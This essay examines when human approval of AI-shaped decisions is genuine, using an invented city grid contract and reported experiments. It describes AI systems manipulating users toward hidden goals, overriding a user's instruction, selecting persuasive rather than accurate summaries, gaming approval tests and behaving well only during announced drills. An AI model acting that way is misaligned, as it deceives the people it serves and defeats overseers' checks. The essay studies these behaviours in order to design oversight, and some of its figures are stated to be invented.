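In November 2026, AI industry leaders argued publicly over whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some of Anthropic's employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to such systems. Supporters cite self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive far less, if at all, once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. Meta's Alexandr Wang and OpenAI's Sam Altman spoke against a handover, though neither named Anthropic.

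Plato made a similar argument against democracy. He wrote that a sick man goes to a physician, and that someone who wants to be governed should go to a person who is able to govern. Anyone who thinks consent exists only to protect people will find this hard to answer if AI becomes better at governing than any human. Someone who values non-domination can reply that people under a wise and kind ruler are still at the ruler's mercy.

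Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering free will. Amodei distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Mills had quoted him as saying that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but would also want to stay in charge in many cases even if they decided less well. Axios, which published the original report, stood by it.

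Amodei's distinction fits the limits on waivers fairly well. A passenger can go back to driving, whereas a society that let an AI govern it might be unable to take power back. But people who delegate only tasks might also become unable to resume control if those tasks add up. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. It would be safer to ask whether people could reverse each delegation in practice, and to keep asking as they lose the relevant skills.

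Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, asks where the consent of most of humanity would come in. She discusses the writer Scott Alexander, who suggests that once people are satisfied that a godlike AI is fully aligned, they tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". This is the kind of general consent that bioethicists distrust, given for all of humanity. It is also unclear who would give it, since a few thousand people at AI companies might be satisfied with the AI's values before most of the world had heard the question.

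Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, complains that those who reject a handover have no better plan. Apart from not building superintelligent AI in the first place, he thinks the alternatives he knows of are worse or would collapse. Even if he is right, the lack of a good alternative would not show that people had consented. On Miller and Wertheimer's account, it matters who took the alternatives away. A company could hardly rely on the public's acceptance of a handover if its own work had helped make it unavoidable. It might answer that its competitors would have built the same systems. That could reduce its blame, but it would not mean the public had agreed.

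Many people in the industry may be resigned. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture in October about what he calls a "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Ball rejects the view, partly because AI has displaced workers more slowly than people who hold it would have predicted. He later published the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), noting that the views were his own. If he has described the industry correctly, the people who share this consensus have not authorised the outcome in Faden and Beauchamp's sense, because accepting an outcome as settled is not giving permission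 for it.

### Duties of loyalty

Some writers would rely less on the user's permission and more on the duties of the company behind the AI. A fiduciary is someone who has undertaken to act in another person's interests, as a trustee or a lawyer does. Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that developers become fiduciaries when they design an assistant to present itself as acting for its users and the users reasonably rely on it.

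Lange thinks such developers have four duties. Loyalty forbids them to put their own interests ahead of the user's. Care requires them to look for harm, including harm that builds up too slowly for users to notice. Good faith limits their reasons for changing the assistant, and candour requires them to tell users about important changes.

These duties could protect people where consent offers little protection. Helen, the retired teacher, could not have noticed a gradual change in her assistant by reading one reply at a time, but its developer could have looked for it by comparing thousands of conversations. The duty of loyalty also applies before anyone suffers a loss. A trustee who puts the trust's money into a business she profits from has breached her duty even if the business succeeds.

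Lange would require a developer to eliminate a conflict of interest or, if it can't, to keep the conflict from affecting its judgment. If neither is possible, the developer must stop the activity. *Moore* only required the doctor to disclose his interest, and in the experiments with coin jars and dice, disclosure often made things worse. Erickson relies more on disclosure. If an assistant's company took money from payday lenders, the assistant would have to tell a user who asked about small-business loans, though it could refuse to advise her if the conflict was serious enough.

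More than ten years ago, the legal scholars Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain proposed fiduciary duties for digital platforms, but the idea never became established in law. Marks thinks it failed because platforms lack a defined purpose and users do not meaningfully delegate anything to them or depend on them as they would on an adviser. Companies now market AI systems as advisers and therapists, which invites that dependence. Critics of the older proposal also worried that it would be hard to enforce and might prevent stronger regulation. Lange therefore limits his own proposal to assistants that people use over long periods, and offers it as an addition to regulation.

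Loyalty still cannot replace consent. McLellan believed she was acting in her patient's interests when she kept a risk from Nadine Montgomery. A loyal AI might leave an option out of the board's papers for a similar reason. Doctors are fiduciaries, according to Erickson, but they still have to ask before they operate. Erickson recognises the danger that an assistant might overrule users for their own good, such as by refusing to recommend a vape, and thinks it should generally warn them and then answer.

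For the energy board, loyalty would matter most between votes, when the AI would make thousands of decisions that no member saw. But the board would be the AI's user, while the residents would live with the results. Lange leaves conflicts between users for later work, and the residents might not count as users at all. A supplier loyal only to the members might help them win re-election by delaying a price rise until after polling day. The contract would have to say that the supplier owed loyalty to the residents as well.

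## Criteria for genuine approval, worked through on one decision

A duty of loyalty would govern how the supplier behaved once its AI was running the grid. Before that, the city would have to decide whether the energy board's vote had really authorised the contract. The conditions for valid consent and the law of undue influence suggest seven criteria for making that decision.

| Criterion | Evidence that would satisfy it | How to pass it emptily | Repair |
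|---|---|---|---|
| The board hears the material facts and the options the AI dropped | A statement of risks, and a list of every option considered, with reasons for dropping any | Put the best alternative on page 300 | The city's engineers list the options themselves before they see the AI's list |
| Someone other than the AI checks understanding | Each member's own answers to open questions | Members memorise answers from the AI's briefing | Ask about situations the briefing did not cover |
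| Members are able to judge this decision, with more careful checks at higher stakes | Members can compare the main consequences in ordinary terms | A simple summary omits whatever is hard to explain | Shrink the decision until members can judge it |
| No influence controls the decision | The AI's instructions, rejected drafts and conversations, and views that survive an opponent's summary | Hand over thousands of pages of logs | An outsider picks out the passages that matter |
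| Members who rely on the AI get independent advice | An adviser with no stake reads the original documents and meets the members alone | The adviser reads only the AI's summary | Pay for enough time, and have the board answer each objection in writing |
| The board has a real power to refuse | A workable plan for what happens after a no | Hold a vote with no such plan | Cost and fund the alternative before the vote |
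| The board can withdraw its approval | Exit terms, and staff who have recently run the grid without the AI | An exit clause that nobody could use | Regular drills, and a copy of the data in the city's hands |

Genuine approval has to meet all seven criteria. Someone who understands a contract perfectly but cannot refuse it has not genuinely approved it.

### Where the criteria come from

Each criterion has a source in medicine or law, but most need some adaptation. The duty to disclose material risks and alternatives comes from *Montgomery*. The duty to list dropped options is an adaptation, because *McCulloch* does not require it. Teach-back is an established way to check a patient's understanding, but the rule that the AI may not run the check is new.

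The Mental Capacity Act assesses a person's ability to make a particular decision, but applying that idea to healthy people who face a very complex plan goes beyond the Act. The requirement that nobody else control the decision comes from Faden and Beauchamp, but using an AI's rejected drafts to test for control is an adaptation. *Etridge* concerned independent advice for wives in dealings with banks, so extending it to people who depend on software is also an adaptation.

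*Kaimowitz* and *Thorne* both support asking what a person would lose by refusing. The last criterion, a way out of the AI contract, departs furthest from medicine. Participants can leave a trial, but a patient's consent to an operation remains valid even though she cannot withdraw it once the operation is finished. An AI contract should have a way out to prevent domination by the supplier.

### Keeping the criteria from becoming a formality

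*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), a paper on delegating work to AI agents, warns that any approval form becomes a formality if nobody checks what people enter. An eighth or ninth criterion would therefore add little. Most of the repairs in the table assign some of the checking to a person who has no reason to want the decision approved.

An approver may also sign something other than what she decided. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) ran an experiment with 360 people in which an AI assistant was told to write a cancellation letter. In one version, the assistant instead wrote a letter asking for a suspension, and 75 percent of participants sent it. Some may have come to prefer a suspension, but 11 of those who sent the letter still said they wanted to cancel. When the assistant openly resisted the instruction, fewer people sent a letter, but the letters they sent followed the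 instruction. The city clerk should therefore compare the contract the chair signs with the text the members discussed.

*Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on social robots, argues that even a fully informed user has not consented if the decision was never truly hers. This is a good reason to examine influence separately from understanding. Taken literally, though, the argument would invalidate most decisions, so the criterion excludes only influence that controls the decision.

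Organisations often look for such influence by asking users about it. A checklist in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) includes logging conversations where manipulation is a risk, writing down what separates legitimate influence from manipulation, and collecting complaints. The logs would help the city's lawyers a good deal, but complaints would help much less because fewer than a quarter of the eBook readers who talked to a persuading chatbot noticed any steering.

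Warnings that explain the influence while it is happening can work better than the "Sponsored" labels in that experiment did. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. Some of them saw on-screen warnings that named each manipulative tactic as it appeared, highlighted the wording and identified the incentive behind it. Their beliefs moved 78 percent less towards the chatbot's goal than other participants' beliefs did. Every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative, so the result does not show whether the same warnings would make people distrust an honest one.

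In earlier interviews with 12 people, Smith and colleagues found that hardly anyone used a side panel listing every tactic so far, because there was too much in it. Board members would have the same trouble with a complete set of logs.

### Who has to prove that an approval was genuine

For most decisions, people should assume that an approval is genuine unless someone gives a reason to doubt it. Otherwise, any board could escape a bad bargain by pointing out that it had used a chatbot. But if the approver depended on the AI and the approver's own interests don't easily explain the decision, the party relying on the approval should have to prove that it was genuine, as under the presumption of undue influence.

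The supplier would have most of the evidence, such as the AI's rejected drafts. The two possible mistakes also differ greatly in severity. A city that wrongly treats a genuine approval as nominal loses a few months and votes again, but the opposite mistake may leave it without control of its grid for a decade.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) gives another reason, from Britain's data protection law. Companies have an incentive to add a person to an automated process because doing so may exempt them from the safeguards for solely automated decisions. It is fair to ask a company that benefits from having a human approver to show what the approver did.

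A refusal should not normally need this kind of proof. A badly informed refusal leaves the grid as it was, and the supplier can return with a better explanation. But if refusing is also dangerous, for instance because the old control system is about to fail, the lawyers would need to check that members understood the consequences of both answers.

### Stakes and reversibility

How strictly to apply the criteria depends on how much harm a mistake could do and how long it would take to undo. Suppose a mistake costs the city £10,000 a day. The total is £10,000 if engineers can reverse it the next morning, but about £7.3 million if the city must give two years' notice to end a contract, even if the board notices the mistake at once.

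| Kind of decision | Example | What approval needs |
|---|---|---|
| Small and easy to reverse | Switching power between lines | A standing approval with limits, and checks on a random sample |
| Significant, but reversible within weeks | Changing summer prices | Disclosure of risks and alternatives, a written reason from the approver, and freedom to say no |
| Severe or hard to reverse | Handing over the grid for ten years | All seven criteria in full |

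Higher stakes call for more careful checking, but not for more able board members, for the same reason that a sliding scale for decision-making capacity should not require more ability as the stakes rise.

Some recent proposals make similar distinctions. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) would let AI agents carry out low-risk, reversible operations by themselves but require a person's approval for anything sensitive, irreversible or high-impact, such as permanently blocking a bank account. If nobody answers in time, the system cancels the action or keeps it on hold, so silence never counts as approval. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) suggest that AI companies disclose which decisions they reserve for humans, such as those about large training runs, and report any case in which an AI made one of those decisions anyway.

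People also seem to become warier as an AI's role grows. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants could choose an AI adviser or decline to have one. They declined in 12 percent of choices when the AI would only be consulted, 27 percent when it would draft something and 38 percent when it would act, so they accepted an AI in most cases even for the last role. These preferences may not be the right basis for a city's limits on AI.

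### The grid contract, criterion by criterion

Suppose the board's nine members are about to vote, six of them expect to vote yes, and the city's lawyers have obtained the supplier's records. The details of the case are invented.

The papers describe three options: the ten-year contract, a fifteen-year contract and the present system. They explain the risk of a cyberattack and disclose that the AI has never run a grid through an ice storm. But the records show that the AI also considered a two-year trial, and an arrangement in which it would advise the engineers while they kept control. It dropped both as "less efficient". A reasonable member would want to know about these two options, so the papers fail on disclosure.

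The lawyers then ask each member a few open questions. All nine know that the AI would control the grid from the first day, but four think the city could leave at a month's notice. The contract requires two years' notice, and the lawyers show them the clause. A week later, the lawyers ask how soon the city could leave if the supplier doubled its charges in the third year, and all nine answer correctly. The members now understand the contract well enough, which they did not a week earlier.

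The members can also judge it. They cannot check the forecast of fewer power failures themselves, but the chief engineer has tested it against five years of records. They can weigh fewer failures and lower costs against a long loss of control. They are also aware that nobody knows how the AI would perform in an ice storm.

The evidence on influence is less clear. The AI wrote five summaries and submitted the one it predicted would win the most votes. The city's engineers ranked that summary third for accuracy, so the process favoured approval over accuracy. This does not prove that the summary changed anyone's mind.

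*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,500 people in which a chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's existing leaning. Surprisingly, talking to the chatbot brought users' decisions closer together rather than making them more extreme.

The lawyers give the members a second summary of the same terms, written by an opponent of the contract. Two of the six supporters switch to no. At least two votes evidently depended on who had described the contract, though the opponent's wording may have swayed those members just as the AI's did. The board fails this criterion until its members have compared the two summaries and can explain their votes without relying on either.

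The board relies on the AI. The city uses the supplier's forecasts every day, and the members have approved all forty of the AI's earlier proposals, including the faulty ones. The city hires an outside engineer with no tie to the supplier, but gives her one week and only the AI's summary. She finds nothing wrong. Because her only information came from the supplier's AI, the board has not had independent advice.

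The city might not have solved this by checking the contract with its own AI, particularly if the supplier's AI was stronger. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents traded goods on people's behalf without asking them to sign off on any deal. In some runs, each participant had an even chance of getting a weaker model. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that people with the weaker agents got worse prices, yet the two groups rated the fairness of their deals almost the same, at 4.06 and 4.05. A board could likewise feel well represented by its AI and still get a worse deal.

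The members are free to refuse. The city still has its engineers and its control room, and the supplier has promised in writing to continue the forecasts whatever they decide. Refusing would leave the city with as many power failures as it has now, which is inconvenient but not a threat.

Withdrawal is the worst problem. The contract lets the city leave with two years' notice, but it closes the control room after eighteen months, and the supplier keeps the operating data. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Whoever is in control has to be able to sense what is happening, decide what to do, intervene and change their goals. By the third year, the city could still decide to leave, but it would know only what the supplier reported about the grid and would have no staff to run it.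 The notice period gives the city time to rebuild its staff, if enough trained people are available to hire.

The board therefore fails on disclosure, influence, independent advice and withdrawal. If it voted yes now, its approval of the ten-year handover would be nominal, and the supplier, which has the burden of proof, could not show otherwise. A court might still enforce the contract, and the contract might even be a good one.

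The city could fix most of this in a few months. It could add the two dropped options to the papers, have its engineers write a new summary, and give the outside engineer the full contract and two months to read it. The supplier could agree to keep the control room open, give the city a copy of the data, and let engineers run the grid without the AI one weekend a month. If the members still wanted the contract after that, their approval would be genuine, even if they came to regret it.

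### An invented test

The lawyers can never know how the same board would have voted if the AI had argued the other way. Researchers could estimate this using many comparable panels. All figures in the following example are invented. Each panel reads either a sound contract or a version with a serious flaw that a careful reader could find. The researchers randomly choose whether an AI argues for or against the contract.

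| Panels approving | AI argues for | AI argues against | Effect of the AI's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound contract | 88% | 40% | 48 points |
| Flawed contract | 80% | 25% | 55 points |
| Effect of the contract's quality | 8 points | 15 points | |

On average, the AI's position moves approval by 51.5 points and the contract's quality moves it by 11.5.

The 51.5 points would not by themselves show manipulation, because an honest adviser also changes people's minds, as in the Bayreuth experiment on investments. People who know little about power grids may be sensible to follow an adviser that knows more. If the four approval rates had been 100, 50, 50 and 0 percent, the AI's position would have changed approval by 50 points, almost the same amount. But the contract's quality would also have changed it by 50 points, and the panels would clearly have been paying attention to both.

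In the invented results, the AI's position affects approval about four and a half times as much as the contract's soundness does. When the AI argues for the contract, as a supplier's AI presumably would, panels approve the flawed version almost as often as the sound one. Given 100 sound contracts and 100 flawed ones, they would approve 88 of the sound ones and 80 of the flawed ones. Approval alone would therefore raise the estimated chance that a contract was sound only from 50 to 52 percent, which makes it almost useless as a check.

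The two figures don't establish the cause. The AI may have overridden the panels' judgment, or the panels may never have been able to spot the flaw. A third group of panels with no AI would help to separate these explanations. If they approved 70 percent of sound contracts and 30 percent of flawed ones, the AI's advocacy would have cut a 40-point difference to 8, and the problem would be its influence. If they approved 55 percent of sound contracts and 50 percent of flawed ones, the panels would have lacked the ability to judge the contract even without the AI.

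To establish manipulation, the researchers would also have to read what the AI wrote, because it might have hidden the flaw or pointed it out to panels that did not care. The number of panels matters too. With 100 in each condition, chance could fairly easily produce a difference of 8 points but would be very unlikely to produce one of 55.

### What a real experiment found

Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran the closest published test in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*. Joren and Tamkin work at Anthropic, which makes the AI agent used in the experiment. Fifty professional analysts spent about an hour estimating whether an advice programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommended expanding or ending it. In their analysis, they made four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity, each between two defensible options.

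A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), its hidden instructions also required it to stay honest, not to falsify data, and to give way if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts chose the agent's favoured option 86 percent of the time and the other option 14 percent of the time, so they chose a given option about 72 points more often when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the other one. KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

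A separate coin flip set the agent's position on the final recommendation. That position made a difference of only 17 points, which could have been chance. But the agent's positions on the earlier choices correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. Herdagdelen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. If it holds up, an AI can largely settle a decision through technical steps before anyone argues about the decision itself. The energy board's engineers should therefore look at how the AI measured reliability as well as what it recommended.

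Afterwards, more than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent.

The 72 points correspond to the 51.5 in the invented test, and likewise do not show manipulation, since the agent made an honest case for a defensible option. The experiment has no equivalent of the test's other figure, because none of the options was bad. Measuring it would require a planted flaw. Pistillo and colleagues make a similar proposal, that AI companies report how often staff override deliberately flawed proposals on the most important decisions.

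American airport security tests screeners by projecting images of fake weapons onto their X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories must test samples whose results the senders already know. Pistillo and colleagues say that no AI company has published a comparable test of the people who review what its automated monitors miss. They also warn that reviewers who suspect a test may behave differently, so such tests probably overstate how well reviewers perform.

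Another weakness of the override rate is that a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The invented panels rejected 20 percent of the flawed contracts that the AI supported, but they also rejected 12 percent of the sound ones. A company should report both numbers. The energy board could run a small version of this test by having its engineers plant a fault in one or two routine proposals a year. The engineers would tell members about the practice beforehand and reveal each fault before anyone acted on the vote.

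### When approvals come too often

The most practical objection is that applying the criteria takes too much time. A board can spend months on a ten-year contract, but not on every decision an AI makes. According to Pistillo and colleagues, automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of AI agents' work each week, and staff read about 50 of them. At that volume, nobody could apply all seven criteria to every flagged record.

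The board could instead apply the criteria in full once, to a class of decisions. It might let the AI switch power between lines for a year, with a spending limit and a list of effects it may not cause. Only actions outside those limits would come back for approval, and engineers would check a random sample of the rest. Under the British regulator's draft guidance, a decision about a particular person, such as cutting off a household's supply, needs its own review, so sampling would not be enough.

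Reviewers could also save time by focusing on cases where the AI is uncertain. *Unequal Uncertainty* points out that they may then rubber-stamp the cases where it is confident. An AI can be confidently wrong, so the random sample should include those cases.

The same paper suggests that making reviewers give reasons for agreeing or disagreeing is probably the strongest safeguard against rubber-stamping, though it says the best way to do this needs more study. As the analysts' experiment shows, most of the reasons on file could be the AI's own. To guard against this, members could write down their views before they see the AI's. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* cites a 2021 experiment in which deciding first reduced people's overreliance on AI, but people liked and trusted the arrangement less. A board that does this a few times a year can probably put up with that drawback.

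A supplier could avoid the strictest checks by splitting one handover into forty small ones, so the limits should apply to the total amount of control handed over. For example, the AI's standing approval could lapse once the AI controlled more than a fifth of the grid, regardless of how many handovers it took.

### An AI that learns to pass

If developers rewarded an AI whenever an approval met the criteria, it might learn to coach members through the lawyers' questions without helping them understand the contract. The scoring model that Sharma and colleagues tested suggests that training an AI to be helpful, honest and harmless might not prevent this. But an AI that learned to prepare members for questions it could not predict might have learned to explain things well.

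The lawyers can make coaching harder by writing new questions each time and keeping them where the supplier's AI cannot read them. Developers can keep old tests out of the AI's training. A far more capable AI might still predict the questions, and Kumar has this worry about any sign of consent that the AI can influence.

Some of the criteria are harder to fake than others. Evidence of understanding consists mostly of words, and these systems are good at producing persuasive words. The power to refuse or withdraw depends on facts that the AI could not change by persuasion, such as whether the city's engineers ran the grid by themselves last Saturday. The AI might behave unusually well during a drill it expected, so some drills should be unannounced. As AI systems become more capable, the city should rely less on what members can say about a contract and more on whether the city can get out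 of it.

### Human decisions that would fail too

Many ordinary approvals would not meet these criteria. Boards approve consultants' plans that few members have read, and experts are often wrong about what influenced them. In an experiment that The Transmitter describes, researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered prices. The listed price affected the agents' valuations as much as the students', even though the agents averaged seven to nine years of experience. The students admitted this influence, but most of the agents said they had relied on the property and their own judgment.

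This is partly a reason to apply the criteria to people as well. If a human consultant drafted a contract that put her in charge of the grid for ten years, the board should ask the same questions. For ordinary decisions, though, a city should compare an AI-shaped approval with what its board would otherwise have done, not with what an ideal board would have done.

That comparison may favour the AI. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the analysts' experiment, 55 percent of analyses without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 percent of those with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. A city that refused such help might decide more independently but make worse decisions. The seven criteria test whether the board authorised a contract, so the city needs separate evidence of whether the contract is a good one.

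AI adds a risk that human consultants mostly do not. If three hundred cities take advice from the same model, they might all approve the same bad exit clause, and each board could cite the other 299 as evidence that the clause was sound. IT之家 reports that the researchers warned of this kind of false consensus when many teams use one model. This risk is a reason to set a higher standard for AI-shaped approvals, even if each board is no more careless than before.
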